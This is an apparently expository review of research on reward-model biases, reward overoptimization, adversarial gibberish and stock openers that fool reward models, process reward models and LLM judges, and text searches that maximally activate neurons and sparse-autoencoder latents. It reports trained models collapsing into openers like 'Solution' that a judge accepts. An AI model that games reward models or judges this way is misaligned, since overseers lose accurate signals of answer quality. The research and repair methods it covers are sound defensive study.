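Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up with 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked communion words lower. For the negative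 questions, the pattern reversed. The difference is relative, because both groups averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with 3.7 and 2.3 in the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 in the Gemma-based models.

The same difference was already present in the language models before any reward training. To find the words that best distinguish two language models, the researchers compared the probabilities p and q that the models give to each token as an answer. The plain ratio q/p can be enormous for junk that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

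score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

Suppose p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 for "Freedom", while p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁸ for a junk token. The junk token has the larger log ratio (9.2 against 2.3), but its weighted score is almost zero, while that of "Freedom" is 0.63. With p from a small Gemma model and q from a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that the researchers tried.

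They then trained their own reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in agency and communion narrowed early in training, leveled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 pairs. A third reward model, based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one and still differed from the others after training on 100,000 pairs.

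These runs are the best evidence that the base model causes the difference, since almost nothing else varied. They also show that more preference data can reduce it, at least for these two sets of words. A large gap remained between two reward models trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs, but their developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The "love" and "freedom" models in the first comparison are of this type, so an ordinary reward model may inherit less from its base model than they do.

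### One word compared with a full answer

People normally judge answers of a sentence or more, while these experiments mostly score a single token. The question asks for one word, so "love" is a reasonable reply, but annotators would not have had to judge ".assertFalse". Its low score also has little practical effect, because a language model would almost never give that answer during training. The highest scores matter more, because language models do give answers like "love" and "freedom".

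The agency and communion results come from 54 questions, so they don't depend on the wording of any one question. But the questions are all variations on "What is the best thing?" or "What is the worst thing?", so the results don't show how the reward models would score advice about a career or a family dispute, where a preference for agency or communion could matter to a user.

Reward models also have biases that show up only when they score full-length answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized length so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it on 24 to 63 percent of the questions they otherwise got right.

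Their results on uncertainty seem to conflict with the high scores for "depends" and "subjective". All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this kind of hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. The results probably differ because "depends" is a good reply to a question about the greatest thing ever but a poor one to a question with a definite answer. A word's score as a complete answer to one question is therefore a weak guide to how the same reward model will score a response containing that word to another question.

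## Can gibberish outscore a good answer?

Researchers have found long strings of gibberish that a leading reward model scores far above answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5. They used a search designed to move away from ordinary language. When developers instead train a language model too hard against a reward model, its text usually gets worse but stays more readable than these strings.

### When the score rises and quality falls

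Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using rewards from a model that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. They trained several summarizers with different penalties for departing from the original model, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked them less as the rewards rose.

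The reward models in this project judged ordinary text fairly well. The final 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with human labelers on 66.5 percent of pairs of news summaries, almost as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9 percent). But it was biased toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. This bias does little harm when the reward model ranks existing summaries, but a summarizer trained to maximize its scores can learn to raise them by writing more.

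Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

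They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it declines. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then found that it still fit up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up longer.

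Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will typically score 1 point above average on the gold score, so choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answer.

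The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted their results too. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies the peak as a planning problem, in which developers must decide how far to let the language model move given the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

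Gao and colleagues' gold model is itself a reward model, so its scores for text unlike ordinary writing are also extrapolations. Their setup works well for measuring a gradual decline among plausible answers but is less suited to gibberish, which a person can recognize at a glance.

### Gibberish against GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues tested gibberish directly with a method called TOMPA. A language model writes a response, and a fixed mapping replaces its tokens with others, so the reward model receives nonsense. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly after the mapping, with no penalty for departing from normal text.

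The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The researchers tried two mappings, with 100 prompts and 8 responses to each. They repeated the experiment on a related reward model built on Qwen:

| Response | Llama-based: mean score | Above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based: mean score | Above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
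| GPT-5 | 17.5 | | 8.1 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first mapping | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second mapping | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. Other responses repeated the name of a reserved token, a vocabulary entry set aside for later use.

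The preference formula would convert the second mapping's average lead of 26 points into odds of about 260 billion to one in its favor. Those odds are absurd, but a training program would still use the score.

The effect was weaker on the Qwen-based model, where gibberish led GPT-5's answers by 8.7 and 6.7 points, compared with 16.2 and 26.3 on the Llama-based model. It was still weaker after dividing each lead by the gap between GPT-5's answers and random tokens to put the two models on a common scale. The scaled leads were 0.54 and 0.42 for the Qwen-based model and 0.77 and 1.26 for the Llama-based one. Even on the Qwen-based model, gibberish won more than nine times out of ten.

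Most nonsense in the random baseline scores badly, so these reward models don't give high scores to text just because it is unfamiliar. The mapping alone doesn't produce high scores either, since responses under the second mapping averaged −18 on the Llama-based model before any training. High scores appeared only after the search had selected particular patterns.

The successful strings were selected, but they are also much more repetitive than the random strings, whose 2,048 tokens are drawn independently. A random phrase repeated hundreds of times would be a closer comparison and would show whether repetition accounts for part of the score.

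The gibberish was optimized for these reward models, but GPT-5's answers weren't. The experiment therefore shows that gibberish can outscore a good answer, but not that the highest-scoring string is gibberish. An equally thorough search of readable answers might find some that score higher than the gibberish.

### Why length mattered

Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish from the first mapping at different lengths and scored each piece with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and longer ones scored a little above zero. At 1,792 tokens the average was about 7, well below GPT-5's 17.5. At the full 2,048 tokens it jumped to more than 30.

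The researchers conclude that the score depends on the sequence's length. That is possible, but the last 256 tokens might instead contain something that works without the rest. Scoring those tokens alone would help to separate the two explanations. The search may also have contributed to the jump, because it rewarded only complete responses and not high scores for the earlier parts. The researchers tested only one mapping on one model, so other gibberish may not need to be as long.

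### Scoring the steps of a solution

Process reward models score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use them to train language models to reason and to choose among partial solutions. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. They used Gumbel-softmax with a penalty that gradually forced each mixture of tokens toward a single token.

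| Tokens added | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The search succeeded completely on the smallest model, whose scores run from 0 to 1. The same 100 tokens also raised the scores of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Unlike TOMPA's strings, the tokens were mostly formatting and mathematical connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". These words often introduce a conclusion in real solutions, so the model seems to treat them as a sign of sound reasoning.

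The larger Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. Size may give some protection, as Tiwari and colleagues suggest, but the search could also have worked less well on the larger model. Adding 100 tokens gave no higher score than adding 50, and adding one token lowered the score. These averages come from only eight solutions.

The drop for the Qwen model is even harder to interpret, because its scoring rule is different. A Skywork score depends on the last step, so the researchers could influence it by putting their tokens at the end. The Qwen model is designed to find the first mistake, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the solution scores 0.2, and raising that score requires improving the worst step without damaging the others. The researchers therefore inserted the tokens before the solution, but the search never found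 a string that scored higher than adding nothing.

The same Qwen process reward model was much easier to fool with ordinary reinforcement learning. A small language model trained on its scores reached the maximum reward within 100 steps by always writing "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," while its accuracy on the problems fell to zero. The sentence scored well because it contains no mistake to penalize.

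Training against the smaller Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. The low accuracy is weaker evidence than the high reward, because the language model had little chance of solving these problems. To find out what the reward model was responding to, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded, with the mathematics unchanged. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43 percent of the gain depended on wording. The rest of the gain remained after the rewording, but it can't reflect much correct reasoning if nearly all the answers were wrong.

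### Language models as judges

Developers also use general language models as judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the judge receives a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. The response gets a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

The researchers discovered the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed. The language model had stopped answering questions and wrote only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. They tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in other languages, on five sets of questions. None of these responses answers a question, so the judge is wrong whenever it accepts one.

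| Judge | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

When used as a judge, Qwen2.5 72B marked a single colon as a correct answer to 91 percent of grade-school arithmetic questions. Yet its verdicts on real responses agreed closely with human verdicts. The model dates from 2025 or earlier, so this rate is not a guide to current judges.

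Larger judges were not consistently safer. Among Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low error rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, but errors rose again at 32 and 72 billion. One possible reason is that a capable judge answers the question itself, then compares its own answer with the reference. Consistent with this explanation, removing the question from the judge's instructions reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate on the arithmetic questions from 88 percent to zero. It helped much less on open-ended questions (62 to 50 percent), where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

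Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 67 to 51 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13 to 40 percent.

### Does ordinary training reach such strings?

With the usual penalty for straying from the original language model, Stiennon and colleagues optimize

reward − β · log(new probability of the answer / original probability),

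where β is the strength of the penalty, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas. Besides keeping the summaries close to text that the reward model saw in training, the penalty keeps them varied.

The penalty for long gibberish is large. Suppose a language model learned to give the same 2,048-token string every time, and the original model would have given each token a probability of 1 in 10,000. The logarithm is 9.2 per token, or about 18,900 in total. With an invented β of 0.01, the penalty is 189 points, far more than a lead of 26. Repetition makes later tokens easier to predict, but even at an average probability of 1 in 10, the penalty is 47 points.

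A stock phrase incurs a much smaller penalty. If the original model would give "Solution" as its whole answer once in a million times, always giving it incurs a penalty of only 13.8β, or 0.14 points. This may be why training runs have collapsed into short openers. An opener is also easy to discover, because the language model occasionally produces one by chance, whereas it almost never produces a particular long string of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues' length test suggests a further obstacle to finding such a string. If the first 1,792 tokens score lower than a normal answer, the reward won't move training toward the full string gradually.

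Results from heavy but otherwise ordinary training are consistent with this. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained language models for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In their synthetic test, which also used a gold reward model, the responses often remained good, with only minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Fewer than 3 percent had both an above-average reward and a gold score in the bottom few percent.

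The penalty is not a complete defense, though. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it affected the gold score the same way as stopping training early, and answers at any given distance from the original model were no better with the penalty than without it. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. A language model may also reach some gibberish more easily than TOMPA's strings. Bukharin and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to long responses with nonsense in the middle. A language model could move toward such responses by adding a little nonsense at a time.

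### Retraining on the responses a search finds

Bukharin and colleagues found those responses with a method designed to repair reward models. They train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model, used in place of a human checker, scores very low. Disagreement between the two reward models is a useful warning in extreme cases. In their synthetic test, it correlated strongly with lower quality among the responses the method produced (−0.70), but hardly at all among ordinary responses (−0.05).

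The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses despite nonsense in the middle, another to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and the third to text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 79 to 100 percent of the sampled pairs, depending on the model.

To repair a reward model, the researchers pair each bad response with an ordinary one, mark the ordinary one as preferred, and retrain the model from scratch with about 1,000 such pairs added. They then search for new weaknesses and repeat the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic test, the best quality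 they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was being able to train longer before training went wrong.

Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge in a similar way. They took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled it as a wrong answer, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. The average error rate on the ten empty responses fell to 0.1 percent, and agreement with human verdicts stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which alone reduced the rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. However, one opener still fooled the judge trained only on ordinary examples on more than 10 percent of questions in one set.

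Adding more examples does not always improve a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues got worse results when they added many more than 1,000 pairs, probably because the bad responses were too similar to one another. Their full procedure also takes three times as much computation as ordinary training. Because it relies on disagreement between two reward models, it can miss responses that both wrongly score highly.

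As a different remedy, Gao and colleagues consider collecting fresh human judgments during training to update the reward model. If their formula holds in every round, dividing the same total distance into k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, or 1.39βd for four rounds. The updates would reduce the losses from leaving familiar text, but not those from random error in the reward model.

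No one has tested these repairs against TOMPA's strings. Bukharin and colleagues' search failed after two rounds, which shows only that one kind of search, which starts from readable language, no longer finds anything. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on the gibberish they found to future work. Their two mappings produced different gibberish on the same reward model, so a model retrained on one kind might still give high scores to the other.

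## Which texts most strongly activate one feature of a language model?

A feature inside a language model has no label, so researchers look at the texts that activate it most and try to work out what it responds to. In recent searches, the strongest inputs found were often broken text containing a recognizable word or topic. For instance, in 60 searches on one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B, the highest activation came from a string of fragments ending in "example,".

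### Early attempts

Poerner and colleagues searched for five-word strings in a small network with two parts. Both parts read an image caption word by word. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts what the picture shows. The researchers picked 160 output neurons at random and compared the best string in the captions with the best string from their Gumbel-softmax search. Here are three of the neurons, with activations in parentheses:

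| Neuron | Best string in the captions | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|
| Picture part, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.4) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.5) |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.3) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.5) |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.5) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.3) |

The misspellings come from the network's own dictionary. None of the optimized strings is a sentence, but most of the words in each are clearly related. For the picture neuron, the search dropped "a" and "and" and used the space for "fangs" and more food words. For "umbrella", it kept "under an", which would come right before that word. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the part of the network that predicts words has learned some syntax, while the part that predicts pictures mostly responds little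 to function words. The best captions don't show this difference because they contain function words in both cases.

Unlike neurons in the middle of a network, each output neuron in the word-predicting part stands for a particular next word, so the researchers knew beforehand what it should respond to.

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to adapt the technique to BERT, a much larger network. According to Thompson and colleagues, the attempt did not succeed.

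*Feature Textualization* (2023) optimized a single vector for each of 924 neurons from all 12 layers of BERT, without converting the vectors to tokens. Each vector sat between BERT's usual start and end markers. The vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best single word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000.

The vectors also bore little resemblance to words. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124, slightly less than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7 percent of the neurons, the closest word was not the word that activated the neuron most. The paper concludes that words use only about 3 percent of a neuron's potential and are therefore poor explanations of what it encodes.

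The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. No text can give BERT one of these vectors, so the other 97 percent of the "potential" plays no part when BERT processes text. The comparison also covers only single words, and a phrase might activate a neuron far more than any word by itself. The vectors may also be adversarial inputs from an uninterpretable part of the space, as the paper acknowledges.

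Groups of neurons gave clearer results. For each of 100 words, the researchers chose the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimized one vector for the whole group. The closest word to this vector was the original word in 67 percent of cases, but never when the groups had only ten neurons. The result is partly circular, because the word determined which neurons were in the group. But the groups of ten were chosen the same way, so BERT probably spreads the information about a word over many more than ten neurons.

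### The "example" neuron

By 2024, searches that swap one token for another had become good enough to use on larger models. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO, their search for high activation and fluency together, 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Each run started from 12 random tokens. The table shows the ends of some of the texts it found, from the most to the least fluent:

| End of the text | Activation | Perplexity of the whole text |
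|---|---|---|
| a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 32 |
| the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 45 |
| email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 49 |
| with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 944 |
| to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 1,408 |
| apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 2,165 |
| Thedate*KKril%). example, | 10.16 | 3,498 |
| reported alterations (* ejemplo | 7.64 | 15,678 |

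The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example". It also responds strongly to typing errors such as "exmaple". A corpus search would have to scan a very large amount of text to find such a rare mistake.

Some of the texts combine several of these phrases. Thompson and colleagues report that "i.e. for example" activates the neuron more than the usual phrases do, and suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases, and more strongly when more of them are present. People rarely write "i.e. for example", so a corpus search would probably miss it.

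The texts in the table are a poor test of this explanation, because the words before the final phrase differ too. The two highest activations came from texts with ordinary endings, "so for example" and "example,". The text ending in "so for example" scored 2.8 points more than the fluent text with the same ending. Something in the garbled part must add to the activation, but it isn't clear what.

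The best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, and from 0 to 8.6 among texts with a perplexity below about 150. Activations above 5 come almost exclusively from phrases related to examples, but many other things cause lower activations. A researcher who did only one run and got a best activation of 2.4 might therefore miss the connection with examples.

### The cost of fluency

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons. For one in layer 17, the texts ranged from fluent to nearly unreadable:

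| Text | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 30 |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.03 | 94 |
| UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.62 | 7,854 |

The second text reaches 84 percent of the highest activation and still reads like a clumsy advertisement. The third isn't grammatical, but its topic is still recognizable because it names two American television networks.

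Requiring fluent text lowers the activation much more for other neurons. For one neuron in layer 2, the highest activation from a text with a perplexity below 100 was 2.59, only 39 percent of the 6.71 that the search reached at a perplexity of about 157,000. The text that reached 6.71 began "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours", from which a reader can learn little about what the neuron detects.

To find out which tokens in such a string matter, the researchers try 32 substitutes at each position and record how far the activation falls. If a token can be replaced without lowering the activation, it is probably left over from the search. The layer 2 neuron depends mainly on tokens near the end of the text, while the layer 17 neuron also depends on earlier words. The test identifies which tokens in a string of gibberish affect the activation, but it doesn't show why they do.

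### Latents from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to get features with a single meaning, which should make it easier to interpret the input that activates each feature most strongly.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, collected 205 latents from autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, including detectors for single punctuation marks, references to celebrities and text in German. For 102 of the Gemma latents, the researchers compared texts from several methods with the dataset examples that activate each latent most strongly. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. This corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 20 to 8,100, so the range included some very odd text.

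| Method | Beat the top dataset examples |
|---|---|
| EPO | 95% |
| EPO, with GPT-4o suggesting new versions | 95% |
| EPO, with a diffusion model rewriting the less active tokens | 97% |
| GCG | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% |

GPT-4o received the top dataset examples and an automatically written description for each latent, but not the model's activations. Its low success rate suggests that knowing roughly what a latent is about isn't enough to write a text that activates it strongly. GCG was at a disadvantage because most of its strings were too improbable to count.

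The paper also reports that the best version of EPO reached, on average, 3.8 times the activation of the top dataset example. That figure is doubtful because some of the maximums used to calculate it must be far too low. The researchers divided each activation by the maximum recorded for existing text, so no dataset example should score above 1, but at least one scored 35. The percentages in the table aren't affected, because the researchers divided both texts' activations by the same number.

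Optimized texts also corrected two misleading impressions. The top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but references to famous people from the past activated it even more. The automatic description of another latent misled GPT-4o, but optimizing text with EPO showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

The two improved versions of EPO gained most on latents that respond to a wide range of words. This makes sense if a latent's response builds up over several words, because a search can pack more related words into a short text than a writer would. A search has less to add for a latent that responds only to a semicolon, which existing text already contains.

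Cardoso and colleagues used a larger sample of 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them and how narrowly they respond. Their method, ADAPT, reached a higher activation than EPO on 79 percent of the latents and than BEAST, which only adds likely tokens, on 84 percent. GCG worked better than BEAST in the early layers but slightly worse in the last ones.

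GCG failed on a substantial share of these latents, so the high success rates in *ContextBench* may not apply to latents in general, since Graham and colleagues hand-picked interesting ones. Cardoso and colleagues point out that some latents respond to only one token in the vocabulary, which makes that token hard to find. Until the search reaches it, there may be little activation to guide the search.

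### Can people recognize the pattern?

Thompson and colleagues expected that a search that only maximized activation would produce gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues confirmed that GCG's strings usually mix languages, scripts, punctuation and pieces of words, then tested whether people could still tell from such strings what a latent responds to.

Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged strings for 60 latents. For each latent, they read an explanation of what it detects and some top dataset examples, then rated one string from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty and one from ADAPT, in random order. A rating of 1 meant no discernible pattern, 3 meant a pattern that made sense only with the explanation, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the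 level expected by chance.

Strings with higher activation had clearer patterns. For plain GCG, the correlation between rating and activation relative to the top dataset example was 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in ratings. The paper describes strings that beat the top dataset example as "overwhelmingly interpretable", though it doesn't give a count. Among strings that activated the feature less than that example did, the relationship was less clear.

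The fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's strings got significantly better ratings than GCG's. ADAPT also penalizes improbable text, but mainly late in the search, so its better ratings probably come from finding inputs that activate the feature more strongly.

The raters already knew what pattern to look for, so this test is easier than interpreting an unknown feature. Their ratings show whether a string contains the expected pattern, not whether someone could have discovered the pattern from the string. The choice of latents may also have strengthened the correlation. Fifty came from a sample of the last three layers that favored difficult latents. The researchers added ten more because a search had found text that activated them more strongly than the top dataset example did. Adding cases with high activations widens the range of activations, which tends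 to raise a correlation.

### Why wasn't it all gibberish?

The string that most strongly activates a feature is likely to be gibberish as a whole, because readable strings are rare among all possible strings. But the part of it that causes the activation may still be readable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent's activation is 40 if the last token is "magnet", plus up to 5 from related words earlier in the text and up to 1 from everything else. Any string near the maximum must end in "magnet", but most of its other tokens can be almost anything. Its perplexity may be in the thousands, but a reader can see at once that it relates to magnets. The class impressions for sentiment classifiers similarly had obvious keywords and no grammar.

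The program ADAPT searched for a text that would activate two latents at once, one for the Marvel superhero films and one for magnets. It found "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The string makes no sense as a sentence, but it covers both topics in two adjacent words, "Stark" (Tony Stark is Marvel's Iron Man) and "magnet".

If this explanation is right, it also shows why the fluency penalty had no effect on the ratings. The penalty mostly improves the filler around the keyword, which the raters could ignore.

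The correlation may reflect failed searches as much as successful ones. A search that never finds the token or topic a latent responds to produces a text with a low activation and no visible pattern. A model also has many more latents than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the latents' directions overlap, and an unrelated text can activate a latent weakly but is less likely to activate it strongly.

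These results apply to moderately strong searches. GCG tested at most about 9,600 strings per latent, each ten tokens long. By comparison, the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers on a reward model was 2,048 tokens long and came from a language model trained to raise the score. Nobody knows the maximum activation for these latents, and a longer string, or one found by a more thorough search, might activate a latent strongly without containing any recognizable pattern.

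### Comparison with top dataset examples

Optimized inputs usually activate a feature more strongly than existing text does, but much of the gain comes from text that people wouldn't write. Thompson and colleagues tested 350 random directions in Pythia-12B, 50 in each of seven layers. For each direction, they compared EPO's result with the best passage from 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO's texts produced higher activations when fluency was not limited, but the Pile passages did slightly better when only optimized texts with a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) were counted.

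For the "example" neuron, however, optimized texts with a cross-entropy of 4 (a perplexity of about 55) had activations 1 to 1.5 points higher than anything in 500 million tokens of the Pile. This may be partly because this neuron got 60 runs, while most features get only a few.

For a handful of features, searching for texts takes less compute than scanning a corpus. A search takes about 80 seconds per latent on one graphics card in Cardoso and colleagues' setup, and Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds for a neuron in their larger model. At 80 seconds each, searches for all 16,384 latents of one Gemma autoencoder would take about 15 days, while one pass over a corpus finds top examples for all of them.

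The texts that a corpus search finds depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT suggested a different meaning in each corpus. They called this an interpretability illusion and recommended using several corpora, because a single one would have given a clear but misleading answer.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its analysis may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which probably behave more consistently than neurons in general. It also uses the Pile, which combines many kinds of text, and the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of them. The paper admits that this second safeguard is only partial. If a neuron reaches its maximum only in ordinary prose, for example, all its top examples could still come from the same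 kind of text.

An optimized input doesn't depend on a corpus in this way, but it can create the illusion that a neuron responds to only one subject. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 3 on questions about songs, 4 on historical dates and 5 on people handling documents. A collection with no questions about dates or documents would show only the songs. A successful search for the input with the highest activation would find the documents, whatever collection the researcher had used, but it would miss the songs and the dates.

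Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, combine the two approaches by starting from real text and changing it. Their program works as follows:

1. Take ten of the top dataset examples for a neuron and find the token in each where the activation is highest.
2. Keep only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half of its original activation.
3. Replace each remaining token with a blank to see whether it matters.
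4. Replace the important tokens with likely alternatives from a small version of BERT, and keep the new texts that still produce at least half of the activation.

The result is a small diagram of which tokens activate the neuron and which words must come before them. One diagram shows a neuron that responds to "except" only after certain other words. The diagrams predicted activations on other top examples better than two simpler methods did.

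With this method, Foote and colleagues processed all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one graphics card, or roughly nine seconds each. Most of the words in a dataset example have nothing to do with the neuron, a basic weakness that the second and third steps address. But the program stays close to its starting texts. It might replace "for example" with "for instance", but it is unlikely to find "i.e. for example", or a second meaning that doesn't appear in any of the ten examples.

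### Features with several meanings

A search can reveal that a neuron responds to more than one kind of thing, as it did for Poerner and colleagues' "race" neuron. The caption that activated the neuron most mentioned a horse, but the optimized string also included motorcycles. People rarely describe both kinds of race in one caption, but the search could combine them because each word added to the activation.

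Cardoso and colleagues found that some pairs of latents were impossible to activate together in one string, for instance when both respond to a narrow set of tokens and the program measures both at the same position, which can hold only one token. They succeeded with pairs in which one latent responds to a single token and the other to the general topic.

The same restriction probably applies to the different meanings of the "example" neuron, since many unrelated texts produce activations of up to 5. More computing power won't reveal these weaker meanings, because the search is designed to find only the texts that activate the neuron most strongly.

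The inputs that most strongly activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B didn't share a clear pattern. Some contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", some contained list numbers such as "1:", and some contained the word "depending". The optimized texts exceeded the top dataset example's activation of 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues still couldn't say what the neuron does. Exceeding the top dataset example was a good sign of a clear pattern for the latents in Cardoso and colleagues' test, but evidently it isn't a reliable sign for neurons.

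Running the search from many starting points helps if the feature's different meanings have similar maximum activations, because separate runs often get stuck in different places. ADAPT does something similar within a single run by keeping several groups of strings separate. Thompson and colleagues suggest rewarding variety directly, or looking for texts that activate the same feature through different parts of the network.

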